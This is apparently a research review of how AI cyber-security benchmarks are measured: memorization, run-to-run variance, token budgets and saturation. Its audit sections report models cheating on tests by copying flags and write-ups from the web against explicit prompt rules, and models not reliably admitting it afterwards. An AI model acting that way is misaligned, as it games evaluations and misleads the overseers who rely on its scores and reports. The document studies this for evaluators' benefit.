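Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, propose a subtler test, based on vulnerability repair in Java. Earlier studies usually showed the model the exact lines that contained the flaw, which Camporese and Massacci suspect helps models reproduce fixes they saw in training. They plan to mark a line two, four or eight lines above or below the flaw instead. A model that works from the marked line should then fail, while one that remembers the fix should still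 produce it, however far the marked line is from the flaw.

The paper contains the design and hypotheses but no results. In its one example, the researchers told GPT-3.5 that the flaw was in a line containing only a curly bracket, four lines above the actual flaw, and the model still wrote the developer's fix.

Memory is one explanation for this, but the function in the example is only nine lines long. A competent programmer would notice that a bracket can't be the problem and look at the neighbouring lines. Better models will more often recover from a wrong location without remembering anything, so the test may classify strong models as memorizing ones.

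The design also includes rewritten programs for which no published fix exists. Some have changed control flow, and others have names in another language. Their results may also be hard to interpret. Camporese and Massacci expect a memorizing model to do well on the renamed programs because it can translate the memorized fix, but a model that can work out the fix from the code would also do well. A patch that matches the published one in every detail except the names would be stronger evidence of memorization.

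### Changing the settings with the model fixed

Scores can also change a lot when what a model has memorized stays the same. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 the same 112 historical bugs under different conditions. The bugs come from 84 open-source projects written in C or C++, Go and Rust. Each has a *proof of concept*, an input or short program that triggers the flaw. A patch passes the first test if the trigger no longer works. A stricter test uses checks that the original developers added with their own fix to confirm that the program still behaves as intended.

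In one experiment, the prompt also included instructions for building and testing the software. In another, it also included the proof of concept. The table shows how many bugs the model fixed according to each test.

| Added to the prompt | Bugs | Trigger no longer works | Developers' test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and test instructions | 25 in C/C++ | 18 → 23 | 7 → 9 |
| Build and test instructions | 62 in Go | 45 → 43 | 25 → 26 |
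| Build and test instructions | 25 in Rust | 20 → 21 | 14 → 14 |
| Proof of concept as source code | 62 in Go | 43 → 59 | 26 → 30 |
| Proof of concept, mostly as a binary file | 25 in C/C++ | 23 → 23 | 9 → 9 |

Le and colleagues emphasise the first row, a rise of 20 percentage points, but that is only five bugs, with one run each. Even if no bug went from fixed to unfixed, a paired test would give a 6% probability of chance alone producing a change this large. The effect of the Go programs is much more certain. Only three bugs remained unfixed in the second condition, so at most three can have gone from fixed to unfixed, and the same probability is below 0.1%.

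Le and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain these effects, because the model and the bugs were the same in both conditions. This is mostly right, but a more detailed prompt might also help the model recall a fix it had memorized, for instance if the proof of concept had appeared next to the fix in a public bug report. The researchers took 25 of the 62 Go programs from such reports and wrote the other 37 themselves. If the programs they wrote helped as much as the ones from bug reports, recall would be an unlikely explanation.

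Le and colleagues also argue that a model reciting the published fix would pass the developers' test. With Sonnet 4.0, 38 of the 87 patches that stopped the trigger failed that test, as did 33 of 101 with the newer Claude Opus 4.7. These failures are good evidence that the models did not copy those patches from memory, but they don't show whether the models copied the patches that passed both tests. The number of patches passing both rose from 49 with Sonnet 4.0 to 68 with Opus 4.7, and some of that increase could come from newer training data. Le and colleagues accept that memory may have raised the absolute scores.

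### Patches that repeat the original comments

Sometimes a patch itself shows that the model remembered it. Endor Labs's *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports such cases. The company sells software security products, so it benefits if people worry about insecure AI-written code. On its leaderboard, coding agents must write code that works and is secure, and the prompt prohibits any method of recovering an existing fix. In June, after a first round of unexpectedly good results, the company reviewed the runs and confirmed 182 cases of what it calls cheating. It classified 137 of them (75%) as recall from training.

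The reviewers looked for details that a model was unlikely to invent: comments hundreds of characters long that matched the original word for word, identical typos, or CVE numbers that were not in the prompt. Such details are convincing evidence of memory in an individual case. But the 75% is a share of the confirmed cases, not of all runs, and the post gives no error rate for the classification. A model can also remember the idea of a fix and write it in different words, which the reviewers would probably miss.

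After the review, Claude Opus 4.8's share of secure solutions fell from 23.5% to 14.5% with the Claude Code harness and from 24.7% to 20.7% with Cursor. Recall explains only part of these drops, because Compagna also corrected errors in how the company had scored the security tests. But he considers cheating the main reason for the changes across the leaderboard, and recall was the largest category of cheating.

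### Adding web search

Lookup during a run is easier to study because researchers can add or remove the tools for it and see in the transcript how the model used them. Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and tested it on the same 180 challenges with three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The number solved rose from 68 to 130 out of 540, or from 12.59% to 24.07%.

A difference of 62 is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment changed the prompt as well as the tool. The new prompt required the agent to start with a web search, and its example plan suggested researching "techniques and solutions". An agent that could search but didn't have these instructions might have searched less often.

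The researchers found 71 cheating attempts in the logs. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a published write-up in the other eight. These attempts could account for the whole increase in solves, but subtracting all 71 from the total would overcorrect. If each had led to a separate solve, only 59 solves would remain, fewer than the agent managed without web search. So unless searching made the agent worse at the other challenges, it could have solved some of the challenges with a copied flag anyway.

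Lee and colleagues point out that human players also search the web during competitions, and don't count a search for general techniques as cheating. Web access makes the test more realistic because an attacker would also have a search engine, but less realistic because these old challenges have published solutions and a newly discovered target does not.

A stricter grader doesn't solve the problem either. In one run that Le and colleagues describe, an agent with web access fetched the official repair before writing its own. Its repair then passed both the developers' test and the simpler one.

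### Why audits report 0.3% and 37%

Four audits have looked for this behaviour in cyber evaluations, and their headline figures range from 0.3% to 100%. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* summarises CAISI's search of its past transcripts. In about 0.3% of the Cybench runs, a model succeeded by finding a flag or a walkthrough online. CAISI used a language model to search the transcripts, and people checked every case it counted. There were four such cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, which implies somewhat over a thousand runs in total.

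*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security company Dreadnode, reports the largest figure for cheating on Cybench. The team ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks, once with each of three prompts. The first had no warning about cheating. The second ("standard") included instructions to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The third ("severe") listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Without a warning, 78 of 210 successful runs (37.1%) included an action that the audit classified as cheating.

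Kouremetis and colleagues also cite Meerkat, an April 2026 study that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%). In the fourth audit, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined its own cyber tests and found that every model it checked tried to cheat at least once.

The table shows what each of these figures counts. For Dreadnode's runs, the rates that don't use successful runs as the denominator are calculated from the published totals.

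| Audit | What counts as a case | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | success by means of a looked-up answer | all runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | success by means of a write-up or an overwritten test | successful runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no warning | success with a flagged action | successful runs | 37.1% |
| the same runs | success with a flagged action | all runs | 15.4% |
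| the same runs | any flagged action | all runs | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, severe warning | success with a flagged action | successful runs | 5.9% |
| the same runs | success with a flagged action | all runs | 2.2% |
| AISI | at least one attempt | models | 100% |

Part of the gap comes from different denominators. CAISI divided by all runs, so Dreadnode's comparable figure is 15.4% rather than 37.1%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's 0.3%.

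Instructions also have a large effect. The severe warning reduced Dreadnode's rate from 15.4% to 2.2% of all runs. Among successful runs, the rate with this warning was 5.9%, and its Wilson interval of 3% to 10% overlaps Meerkat's interval of 2% to 5.5%. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators may have had lower rates because their default prompts already discouraged cheating.

The tools differed too. Dreadnode's agents had ready-made tools for searching the web and reading pages, while CAISI's agents had to go online through a command line or a Python program. Of Dreadnode's 167 runs with a flagged action, 161 involved the web. In CAISI's data, only two of 11 models succeeded through lookup. Both were among the more recent and capable models, so the older ones lowered the average.

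Dreadnode also left out the easier Cybench tasks and used only those of medium difficulty. Models tend to look for answers on tasks they find hard. When models were given no warning, the audit flagged 18 of 22 runs on partial-tenacity, one of the hardest of these tasks, but no runs on flecksofgold, which most models solved.

The number of cases counted as cheating also depends on the definition. CAISI counted a case only if the answer led to a success. Dreadnode's audit flagged a web search if the query combined the competition's name with details of the challenge, or contained a word such as "writeup", even if the search returned nothing. It did not flag searches for general techniques. A run therefore counts as a cheated pass even if the model's search found nothing and it then solved the challenge itself.

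AISI instead asks whether an action was outside the scope of the task or against its rules, so the same search can be cheating in one evaluation and allowed in another. Le and colleagues describe a case that is hard to classify, in which an agent read a project's change history, found an earlier fix for a related bug and followed it closely. They treat this as a leak in the benchmark but say that a developer with the same job would have done exactly the same.

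AISI's 100% figure is a very poor measure of how often models cheat, because the more runs an evaluator checks, the more likely it is that every model will have at least one case. A model that cheats in one run out of 100, for example, has a 95% chance of cheating at least once in 300 runs. An attempt to cheat also raises a score only if it succeeds. AISI says that people review the transcripts behind its published results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

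All of these audits can miss cases. Kouremetis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the first reviewer and noticed that it overlooked evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages. Their average transcript had about 111. They added a search for suspicious patterns and a human check of the disagreements, but they did not themselves measure the first reviewer's accuracy. Asking the model under test cannot replace an audit, because models in AISI's experiments did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

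### Why neither score measures the ability

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting two numbers. The pass rate counts every success, and the clean solve rate (which they call the solve rate) counts only successes without a flagged action. Without a warning, the 22 models averaged a pass rate of 41.5% and a clean solve rate of 26.1%. The researchers attribute the 15-point gap entirely to cheating.

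Neither number is the share of tasks that the models could have solved on their own. Suppose a model can solve a task with probability p, looks up the answer in a share l of its runs before it has finished, and succeeds in a share r of those. If it looks up answers at random, then

pass rate = (1 − l)p + lr and clean solve rate = (1 − l)p.

With p = 60%, l = 50% and r = 90%, the pass rate is 75% and the clean solve rate is 30%. The pass rate is too high because it includes tasks the model passed with answers it found, and the clean solve rate is too low because it counts every looked-up task as one the model could not have solved.

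In this example, where lookups are random, an evaluator could recover the 60% by dividing the clean solves by the runs without a lookup. Real models look up answers more often when they are stuck, so the remaining runs are mostly on easier tasks, and the corrected figure would be too high.

Claude Opus 4.8 shows how large the error can be. The table divides its 23 runs in each version into four groups.

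| Instruction | Clean solves | Passes with a flagged action | Failures with a flagged action | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 8 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Standard warning | 20 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Severe warning | 14 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Without a warning, the model solved 8 tasks cleanly, and the audit flagged its runs on the other 15. It might have solved none or all of those 15 on its own, so its ability on this list could be anywhere from 8 to 23 tasks. Excluding the flagged runs would give a score of 8 out of 8, or 100%.

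With the standard warning, the model solved 20 tasks cleanly, at most eight of which it had already solved cleanly without the warning. It therefore solved at least 12 of the 15 flagged tasks by itself, including at least eight of the 11 that it had passed with a flagged action. The first clean solve rate, 35%, greatly understated how many tasks the model could solve by itself.

Each result is a single run, so some of the change may be luck. Kouremetis and colleagues found that the outcome changed 18.9% of the time between paired runs without cheating, and they conclude that differences of four tasks or fewer between two conditions mean little. The rise of 12 is well above that threshold, but it is the largest among the 21 models with valid results in both versions, and chance usually exaggerates the largest of many differences somewhat. The drop from 20 to 14 under the severe warning is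 harder to explain. It may be partly luck, or the threat of failure may have made the model too cautious.

Across those 21 models, the standard warning also raised the number of clean solves from 130 to 174, while the number of passes barely changed, from 205 to 204 out of 483. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest models that would otherwise have looked up an answer tried the task instead, and that some of them succeeded. Other factors probably contributed too. On a challenge called noisy-crc, the audit flagged only two of the 22 runs without a warning, yet clean solves rose from 7 to 15 under the severe warning.

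Comparing runs with no warning to runs with the severe warning gives a better estimate of how much lookup raised the scores. The 21 models passed 42% of their runs without a warning. With the severe warning, when few flagged actions remained, they passed 37% and solved 36% cleanly. This suggests that lookup added about 5 to 7 points on average, rather than 15, with an uncertainty of about 4 points from run-to-run variation alone. Lookup's effect would be smaller if the severe warning also discouraged legitimate work.

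The same comparison weakens the paper's most striking claim, that GPT-5.4's score was inflated fivefold. Without a warning, the model had ten passes, of which two were clean solves. It had nine clean solves with one warning and seven with the other, so its original score was probably too high by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4.

On five of the 23 tasks, no model had a clean solve without a warning. These five tasks account for 40 of the 78 passes with a flagged action.

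| Task | Passes, no warning | Clean solves, standard warning | Clean solves, severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| diffecient | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| partial-tenacity | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| failproof | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| frog-waf | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| robust-cbc | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Models could solve frog-waf almost as often when they worked on their own. On partial-tenacity, failproof and robust-cbc, however, they had only one clean solve in 129 runs with a warning, compared with 20 passes in 66 runs without one. Nearly all of those 20 passes must have depended on a published answer. Looking up answers therefore matters most on the hardest tasks, which are also the ones that separate the strongest models.

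The transcripts include lookups made after long effort and lookups made early on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages on a web challenge before it searched for a write-up, which gave it a step it had not found. It probably could not have finished within that run's limits without the write-up. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised that another challenge came from a 2023 competition after fewer than 40 messages and went straight to the published solution. It had barely tried to solve the challenge, so its lookup is little evidence of what it could do unaided.

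A clean solve also doesn't prove that the model worked out the answer, because it may have memorized a write-up. All 23 challenges come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, before any of the 22 models were released. Opus 4.8 had 20 solves without a detected lookup, but it might solve fewer of 23 new challenges of the same difficulty.

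## Experiments that repeat the same run many times

When Kouremetis and colleagues compared pairs of runs in which no model had cheated, almost one result in five changed between the two runs. Variation on that scale can hide the effects of contamination and lookup, or be mistaken for them. Researchers measure this variation by repeating a run many times with the same model, task and settings.

### Why identical runs differ

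A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a long cyber task this happens thousands of times, and some of the picks determine which command the model runs next.

*Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers of an AI scanning product who complained that repeated scans of unchanged code gave different numbers of findings. It uses a formula to show how random choices within a run make two runs unlikely to match. Suppose a run contains L such choices, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way in two runs. The probability that the two runs match throughout is then at most κᴸ. With 50 choices and κ = 0.95, that limit is about 8%.

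Under the formula, removing half of the 50 choices and halving the chance of a mismatch at each choice both raise the limit to 28%. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that removing choices helps far more than making each one more predictable, for example by lowering the temperature. The formula also describes only how often the paths differ, and two runs can take different paths to the same score.

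Early choices often matter most because later steps build on them. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), the target did not respond to the signal that scanning programs send to check whether a computer is on. A standard scan therefore reported that the target seemed to be down, and the model had to repeat the scan with a different option. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave up at this point in 8 of 100 runs and achieved nothing, but it completed the whole attack in 85 others.

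Some variation comes from outside the model. Attacks that exploit race conditions depend on timing, and computers and online services vary in speed. When Pu and colleagues repeated their 100 kernel tasks, the average run took about 18% longer, but its cost changed by less than 5%, so the model probably did about the same amount of work on a slower system. Under a strict time limit, such a delay can turn a success into a failure. The service that hosts the model can also reject a request, and the harness then determines whether the run continues.

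### Four hundred attacks on one server

In March 2026, Erdem, an independent researcher, had four models attack the same deliberately vulnerable set-up 100 times each over 60 hours. The set-up had a shopping website that accepted database commands hidden in web requests (SQL injection), a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that was open to anyone and held a list of credentials. A full success meant exploiting all three. The instructions listed the tools and the phases of the attack, and the harness ended each run after 25 steps.

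| Model | Temperature | Full successes out of 100 | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 61 | 39 cut short by service errors |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.3 | 85 | 8 gave up at the start, 7 reached the step limit |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3 | 56 | 23 reached the step limit, 21 stopped too early |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.3 | 25 | 52 stopped too early, 20 gave up at the start, 3 reached the step limit |

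Claude's result needs the most correction. During its seven-hour test, Anthropic's overloaded servers rejected 91 of 1,135 requests. The harness recorded each rejection as a refusal by the model instead of retrying the request, and any refusal after the first two steps ended the run.

In an earlier draft, Erdem reported that Claude had refused in 42% of its runs. He then checked the logs and found the same overload message in all 91 cases. These messages had arrived after about half a second, while the model's real answers took two to five seconds. None of the four models kept refusing after the harness reminded it once that the test was authorised, but a safety team that relied on the draft would have thought that Claude often declined to carry out such attacks.

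The published counts allow a better estimate of Claude's success rate, using only the runs without errors. Errors affected 42 runs, three of which still succeeded. The other 58 runs all succeeded, which gives a Wilson interval of 94% to 100%. This estimate may be slightly too high, since longer runs have more opportunities to hit an error and be excluded. But most of the interrupted runs ended after about three steps, before Claude had much chance to fail.

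The errors also came in clusters. When one request was rejected, the next also failed 88% of the time. Claude's success rate at SQL injection fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. The standard interval around 61% assumes independent runs, so it doesn't account for how the result might have differed on a night with fewer errors.

In a separate mistake, Claude ran at a temperature of 1.0 instead of the 0.3 Erdem intended for every model. The harness did not send the setting to Anthropic, so Anthropic's default applied. Erdem discovered this only when he checked the program afterwards.

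### Which comparisons survive

Erdem counts runs interrupted by service errors as failures, which lowers Claude's success rate. He still treats the rates of all four models as comparable, arguing that the errors had nothing to do with Claude's behaviour and so made its rate less precise without biasing it. That would be true if he had excluded the interrupted runs. The reported rates, 61% for Claude and 85% for Gemini, are a poor basis for comparing the two models. Claude did better than Gemini in runs without service errors, but the models ran at different temperatures, so that comparison isn't clean either.

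Gemini and GPT-4o-mini ran at the same temperature and attacked the same virtual machine. Gemini's lead of 29 percentage points has a 95% interval of 17 to 41, so luck doesn't explain it. But the step limit may explain part of it. If GPT-4o-mini had eventually succeeded in all 23 runs that the limit stopped, its score would have been 79%.

Qwen's low score is harder to interpret. Qwen ran on a local computer and had access to its whole history, while the harness gave the other models only the start and about the last five exchanges. Qwen scored too far below Gemini for chance to explain the gap, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from the model and how much from the set-up.

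Erdem also counted how many different sequences of attack phases each model used. GPT-4o-mini used 98 in its 100 runs, Qwen 69, Gemini 48 and Claude 28. He rightly left Claude out of this comparison. Its higher temperature probably increased the variety, while its 32 error-dominated runs reduced it because they were nearly identical.

The SQL injection tool also stored its findings, so 398 of the 400 runs could use results from earlier ones. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds per run without changing the number of steps.

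Even without these problems, 100 runs against one target would show nothing about how much results vary between targets.

### Ten attempts at each task

In the joint exercise by Seah and colleagues, two models each attempted the 79 InterCode tasks ten times. The stronger model (Model E) had a mixture of successes and failures on 39 tasks (49%), and the weaker one (Model F) on 45 (57%). A single attempt could therefore have either succeeded or failed on about half of the tasks.

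These percentages depend on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task 99% of the time has a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, so more repeats would have increased the share of mixed results. A task also counts as mixed whether the model solved it once or nine times.

Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. In theory, the decline should slow gradually, with no special change at five, because run-to-run error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. Five attempts remove 55% of it and ten remove 68%. In one of the exercise's InterCode tests, Model E's score had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between attempts. Averaging five attempts should reduce this to 2.0 points and averaging ten to 1.4, a further drop of 0.6 points that is easy to miss on a chart with wide error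 bands.

Five attempts may not be enough for harder tasks. On Cybench, Model E averaged about 10%, with a standard deviation of up to 3.1 points between attempts. That is fewer points than on InterCode, but around a third of the score. Five attempts are also too few to find rare successes reliably. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, five attempts will all fail in 90% of tests, and ten attempts will all fail in 82%.

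Stronger models may also need more attempts, because tasks that a weak model always fails start to add variance once a better model solves them half the time. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each Cybench task, its score would have a standard deviation of 7.9 points with one attempt per task, 3.5 with five and 2.5 with ten.

The exercise also varied the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. At the higher setting, Model E's average InterCode score was about 39% lower, and it tried more than twice as many different commands. Model F's score hardly depended on temperature. (The report's summary of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models.) Seah and colleagues suspect that two other settings explain the difference. Model F could choose only among the 64 most likely next tokens, and only among those that together made up 95% of the probability. Model E had neither restriction, so a high temperature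 could lead it to choose much less likely tokens. The same temperature therefore doesn't guarantee the same amount of randomness in two models. Anthropic warns in its documentation that even a temperature of zero doesn't remove all randomness.

### One kernel flaw, one hundred tries

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on a flaw he had already found in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Under certain conditions, ksmbd uses a block of memory after releasing it, which may let an attacker take control. Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, just enough to make the flaw detectable, and told it to look for this type of flaw. The model had no tools, interacted with no target system and wrote a single answer in each run, so the differences between runs came from the model and its service.

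Heelan reports that o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and found no flaw in another 66, and that the remaining 28 reports were false alarms. These figures add up to 102, and he doesn't explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

The two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7 that Heelan reports for o3 is uncertain, even with 100 runs of each model. The Wilson intervals are 4% to 15% for o3 and 1% to 8% for Sonnet 3.7, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

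A test with fewer runs could have been misleading. With a success rate of 8%, o3 would fail every run in 43% of ten-run tests, and an evaluator might conclude that o3 couldn't find the flaw at all. The evaluator would need 36 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering all the commands that ksmbd handles. It now found the original flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But one of its other reports described a similar flaw he had not known about, which became CVE-2025-37899. If o3 finds that new flaw once in 100 runs, a researcher who stops after ten has about a 10% chance of seeing it.

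One confirmed success is enough to show that o3 can find an unknown kernel flaw. It is much weaker evidence of how useful the model is, because somebody has to find the correct report among the wrong ones. Heelan puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, which is consistent with two correct reports in 100 runs. He argues that wrong answers hardly matter if they can be filtered out reliably, but in this experiment he had to read the reports himself.

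### Scans that find different flaws

Several studies from 2026 repeat the same search for vulnerabilities and compare the findings. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) used past fixes to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in Pillow, a Python image library, and ran the same scan ten times. A conventional search produced the same matches every time, and GPT-5 mini then judged which were real flaws.

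The totals looked fairly stable, at 125 to 147 findings per run, but the findings themselves differed from run to run. The second run added 32 new findings on average, and the third added another 18. One run covered only a little over half of everything found in the ten runs, three covered 76%, and five covered 86%.

Five flaws in the code were already known. The ten runs together found four of them, while a typical run found one. Someone could truthfully report that the system found either 80% or 20% of the known flaws. More runs also produce more findings to check, many of which may be wrong.

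Repeating a run reveals random errors, but not errors that a model makes every time. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) scanned ten small JavaScript projects with five configurations of Claude, five times each. In one project, all 25 runs wrongly reported SQL injection in a function whose name and input suggest a database query, but which only prints the text and returns an empty list. In the largest project, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort got the same score and missed the same flaws in all five runs.

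The researchers work for Snyk, which sells a conventional scanner, and they used that scanner's findings as the reference list. When Claude found a flaw on the list, it usually found it in every run (134 of 158 cases). Of its 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in every run. Tal and colleagues conclude that Claude's findings outside the list are much less repeatable.

Their matching rules exaggerate the contrast. A finding matched the reference list if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong file. Other findings counted as the same only if they had the same type, file and line. If Claude reported the same problem at line 40 in one run and line 41 in another, it counted as two findings that each appeared once.

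Repeats matter even more when researchers compare two versions of a set-up. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) measures how many confirmed vulnerabilities models find when the harness gives them different information. With the main change tested, GPT-5.5 found 17 fewer vulnerabilities than with the baseline in the first run, and five more in the second. Either run alone would have supported a clear conclusion, but the two conclusions would have contradicted each other. The average, six fewer, is still very uncertain with only two runs.

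A reliable model can still give inconsistent results. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent results in three repeats and likens most of them to a coin flip. But perfect consistency is a strict test. If a model detects each plugin's flaw 95% of the time, it has only a 5% chance of giving three matching answers for every plugin in a set of 20.

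### The compute budget as a hidden setting

The evaluator also decides when a run has to stop, by limiting its steps, time, spending or *tokens* (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Changing the limit can change the score even though the model and tasks stay the same.

In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues set limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens. They simulated other limits by counting a success only if the run had used no more than that many tokens. The gains from a higher limit became small before 1 million tokens, and going from 2.5 to 5 million added almost nothing, even though Model E had reached the 2.5-million limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs.

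The transcripts suggest that a larger budget was of little use because the models kept repeating themselves or stopped early in some runs. Model E made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 29% of its runs. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, usually long before the limit.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the opposite for newer models. AISI and the AI security company Irregular tested models from before and since November 2025 on private cyber tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

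The two results are compatible. The joint exercise never went above 5 million tokens, so it didn't test the range in which AISI saw those late successes. AISI's older models also gained less from larger budgets, as one would expect if they got stuck in the way Models E and F did. AISI also used a different harness, which could condense the earlier part of a run so that the model kept track of more of its work. AISI says it can't precisely separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, although the newer models did better with the same type of harness.

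The plateau at 1 million tokens is therefore a finding about two particular models. An evaluator who used it to set the token limit for a newer model could miss some of that model's abilities. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which would take it past a safety threshold of 25%.

A larger token budget may help partly by giving the model more tries. One run of 50 million tokens uses as much computing as five runs of 10 million. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task in one of the shorter runs, it has a 67% chance of solving it in at least one of five. AISI doesn't compare the two approaches, so it's unclear how many of the late successes needed a single long run. It also warns that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely. The long runs cost about $10 each on average and always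 less than $60, but running many tasks several times each would be expensive.

### One run, the average and the best

In the repeated kernel tests by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 11 of the 100 flaws only in the first pass and 7 only in the second. Counting flaws reproduced in either pass therefore gives a total 18 higher than counting only those reproduced in both.

| Way of counting | Flaws reproduced |
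|---|---|
| First pass | 56 |
| Second pass | 52 |
| Average of the two | 54 |
| Success in both passes | 45 |
| Success in at least one pass | 63 |

The 18 changed results also show how much the total score is likely to vary by chance. On average, the share of tasks that change between two passes is twice the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving a given task, so the average of p(1 − p) here is about 0.09. The standard deviation is then 3 points for one pass and 4.2 points for the difference between two, so a fall from 56 to 52 is quite ordinary.

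Pu and colleagues next retried the 37 flaws that the model had failed to reproduce both times. They got one more success, and further repeats added none. They conclude that the set of reproducible flaws stops changing after three runs. But they repeated only failures, so the total could only rise. Had they also repeated the 45 flaws with two successes, the model would probably have failed on some of them. A few more repeats could also easily miss a flaw that the model reproduces once in 50 tries, as Heelan's experiment suggests.

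The choice between the average and the best run can also change a ranking. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten CTF challenges and gave partial credit for intermediate steps. They ran each test three times, partly because pilot tests had shown generally low variance, but they acknowledge that three runs are few. The table shows the five highest-scoring models, with what appear to be the lowest and highest scores from their three runs.

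| Model | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 29% | 35% | 44% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 19% | 22% | 25% |
| Devstral 2512 | 16% | 21% | 27% |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| Palmyra X5 | 14% | 20% | 25% |

GPT-5.1 Codex Max ranks first by any of these measures, since its worst run beat every other model's best. MiniMax-M1 ranks second by average score and Devstral ranks second by highest score, while MiniMax-M1 and MiMo-V2 Flash tie for second by lowest score.

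## Evaluators' reports that rest on a few hard tasks

Repeating runs doesn't help to separate two models that both solve every task. In April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model had solved 35 Cybench tasks in ten runs out of ten. The best model in the original Cybench test, less than two years earlier, had solved 17.5% of the tasks. (Anthropic left out five of the 40 tasks because of constraints in its own infrastructure, so the score on the full list could be anything from 87.5% to 100%.)

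A benchmark is *saturated* when the strongest models score at or near the maximum. Anthropic wrote that Cybench no longer provides enough information about leading models, and that it was considering whether to keep reporting CTF results. Small grading errors also matter more near the maximum, because if a model solves every task, only those errors can keep its score below 100%. Anthropic found that it had previously marked some correct Cybench submissions as wrong.

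Suppose two models solve the same 90 tasks of a 100-task benchmark, and of the ten hard tasks that remain, one solves four and the other six. Their total scores of 94% and 96% look like a tie, while their hard-set scores of 40% and 60% look like a large lead for the second model. Both gaps reflect a difference of two tasks, each worth one point on the full benchmark and ten on the hard set. Even if the better model solved everything the other did plus two more, a paired test would give a 50% probability of a difference this large by chance.

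Other tests are also approaching saturation. Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of CyberGym's flaws in one run each, leaving about 250 tasks unsolved, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Constantin quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months". RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that simulated networks without active defenders may soon be saturated too, as the CTF challenges have been. Evaluators respond by building harder tests, but these take so long to build and run that few exist.

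### Ten attempts at one network

AISI built one such test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 computers in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

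| Model | Completed | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

Completions doubled, but two equally good versions would differ by at least this much 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

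The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while the April version had never completed it. If AISI also made ten attempts in April, the p-value for that difference is 0.21. Two results in the same direction are better evidence of improvement than one, but they don't show how large the improvement was.

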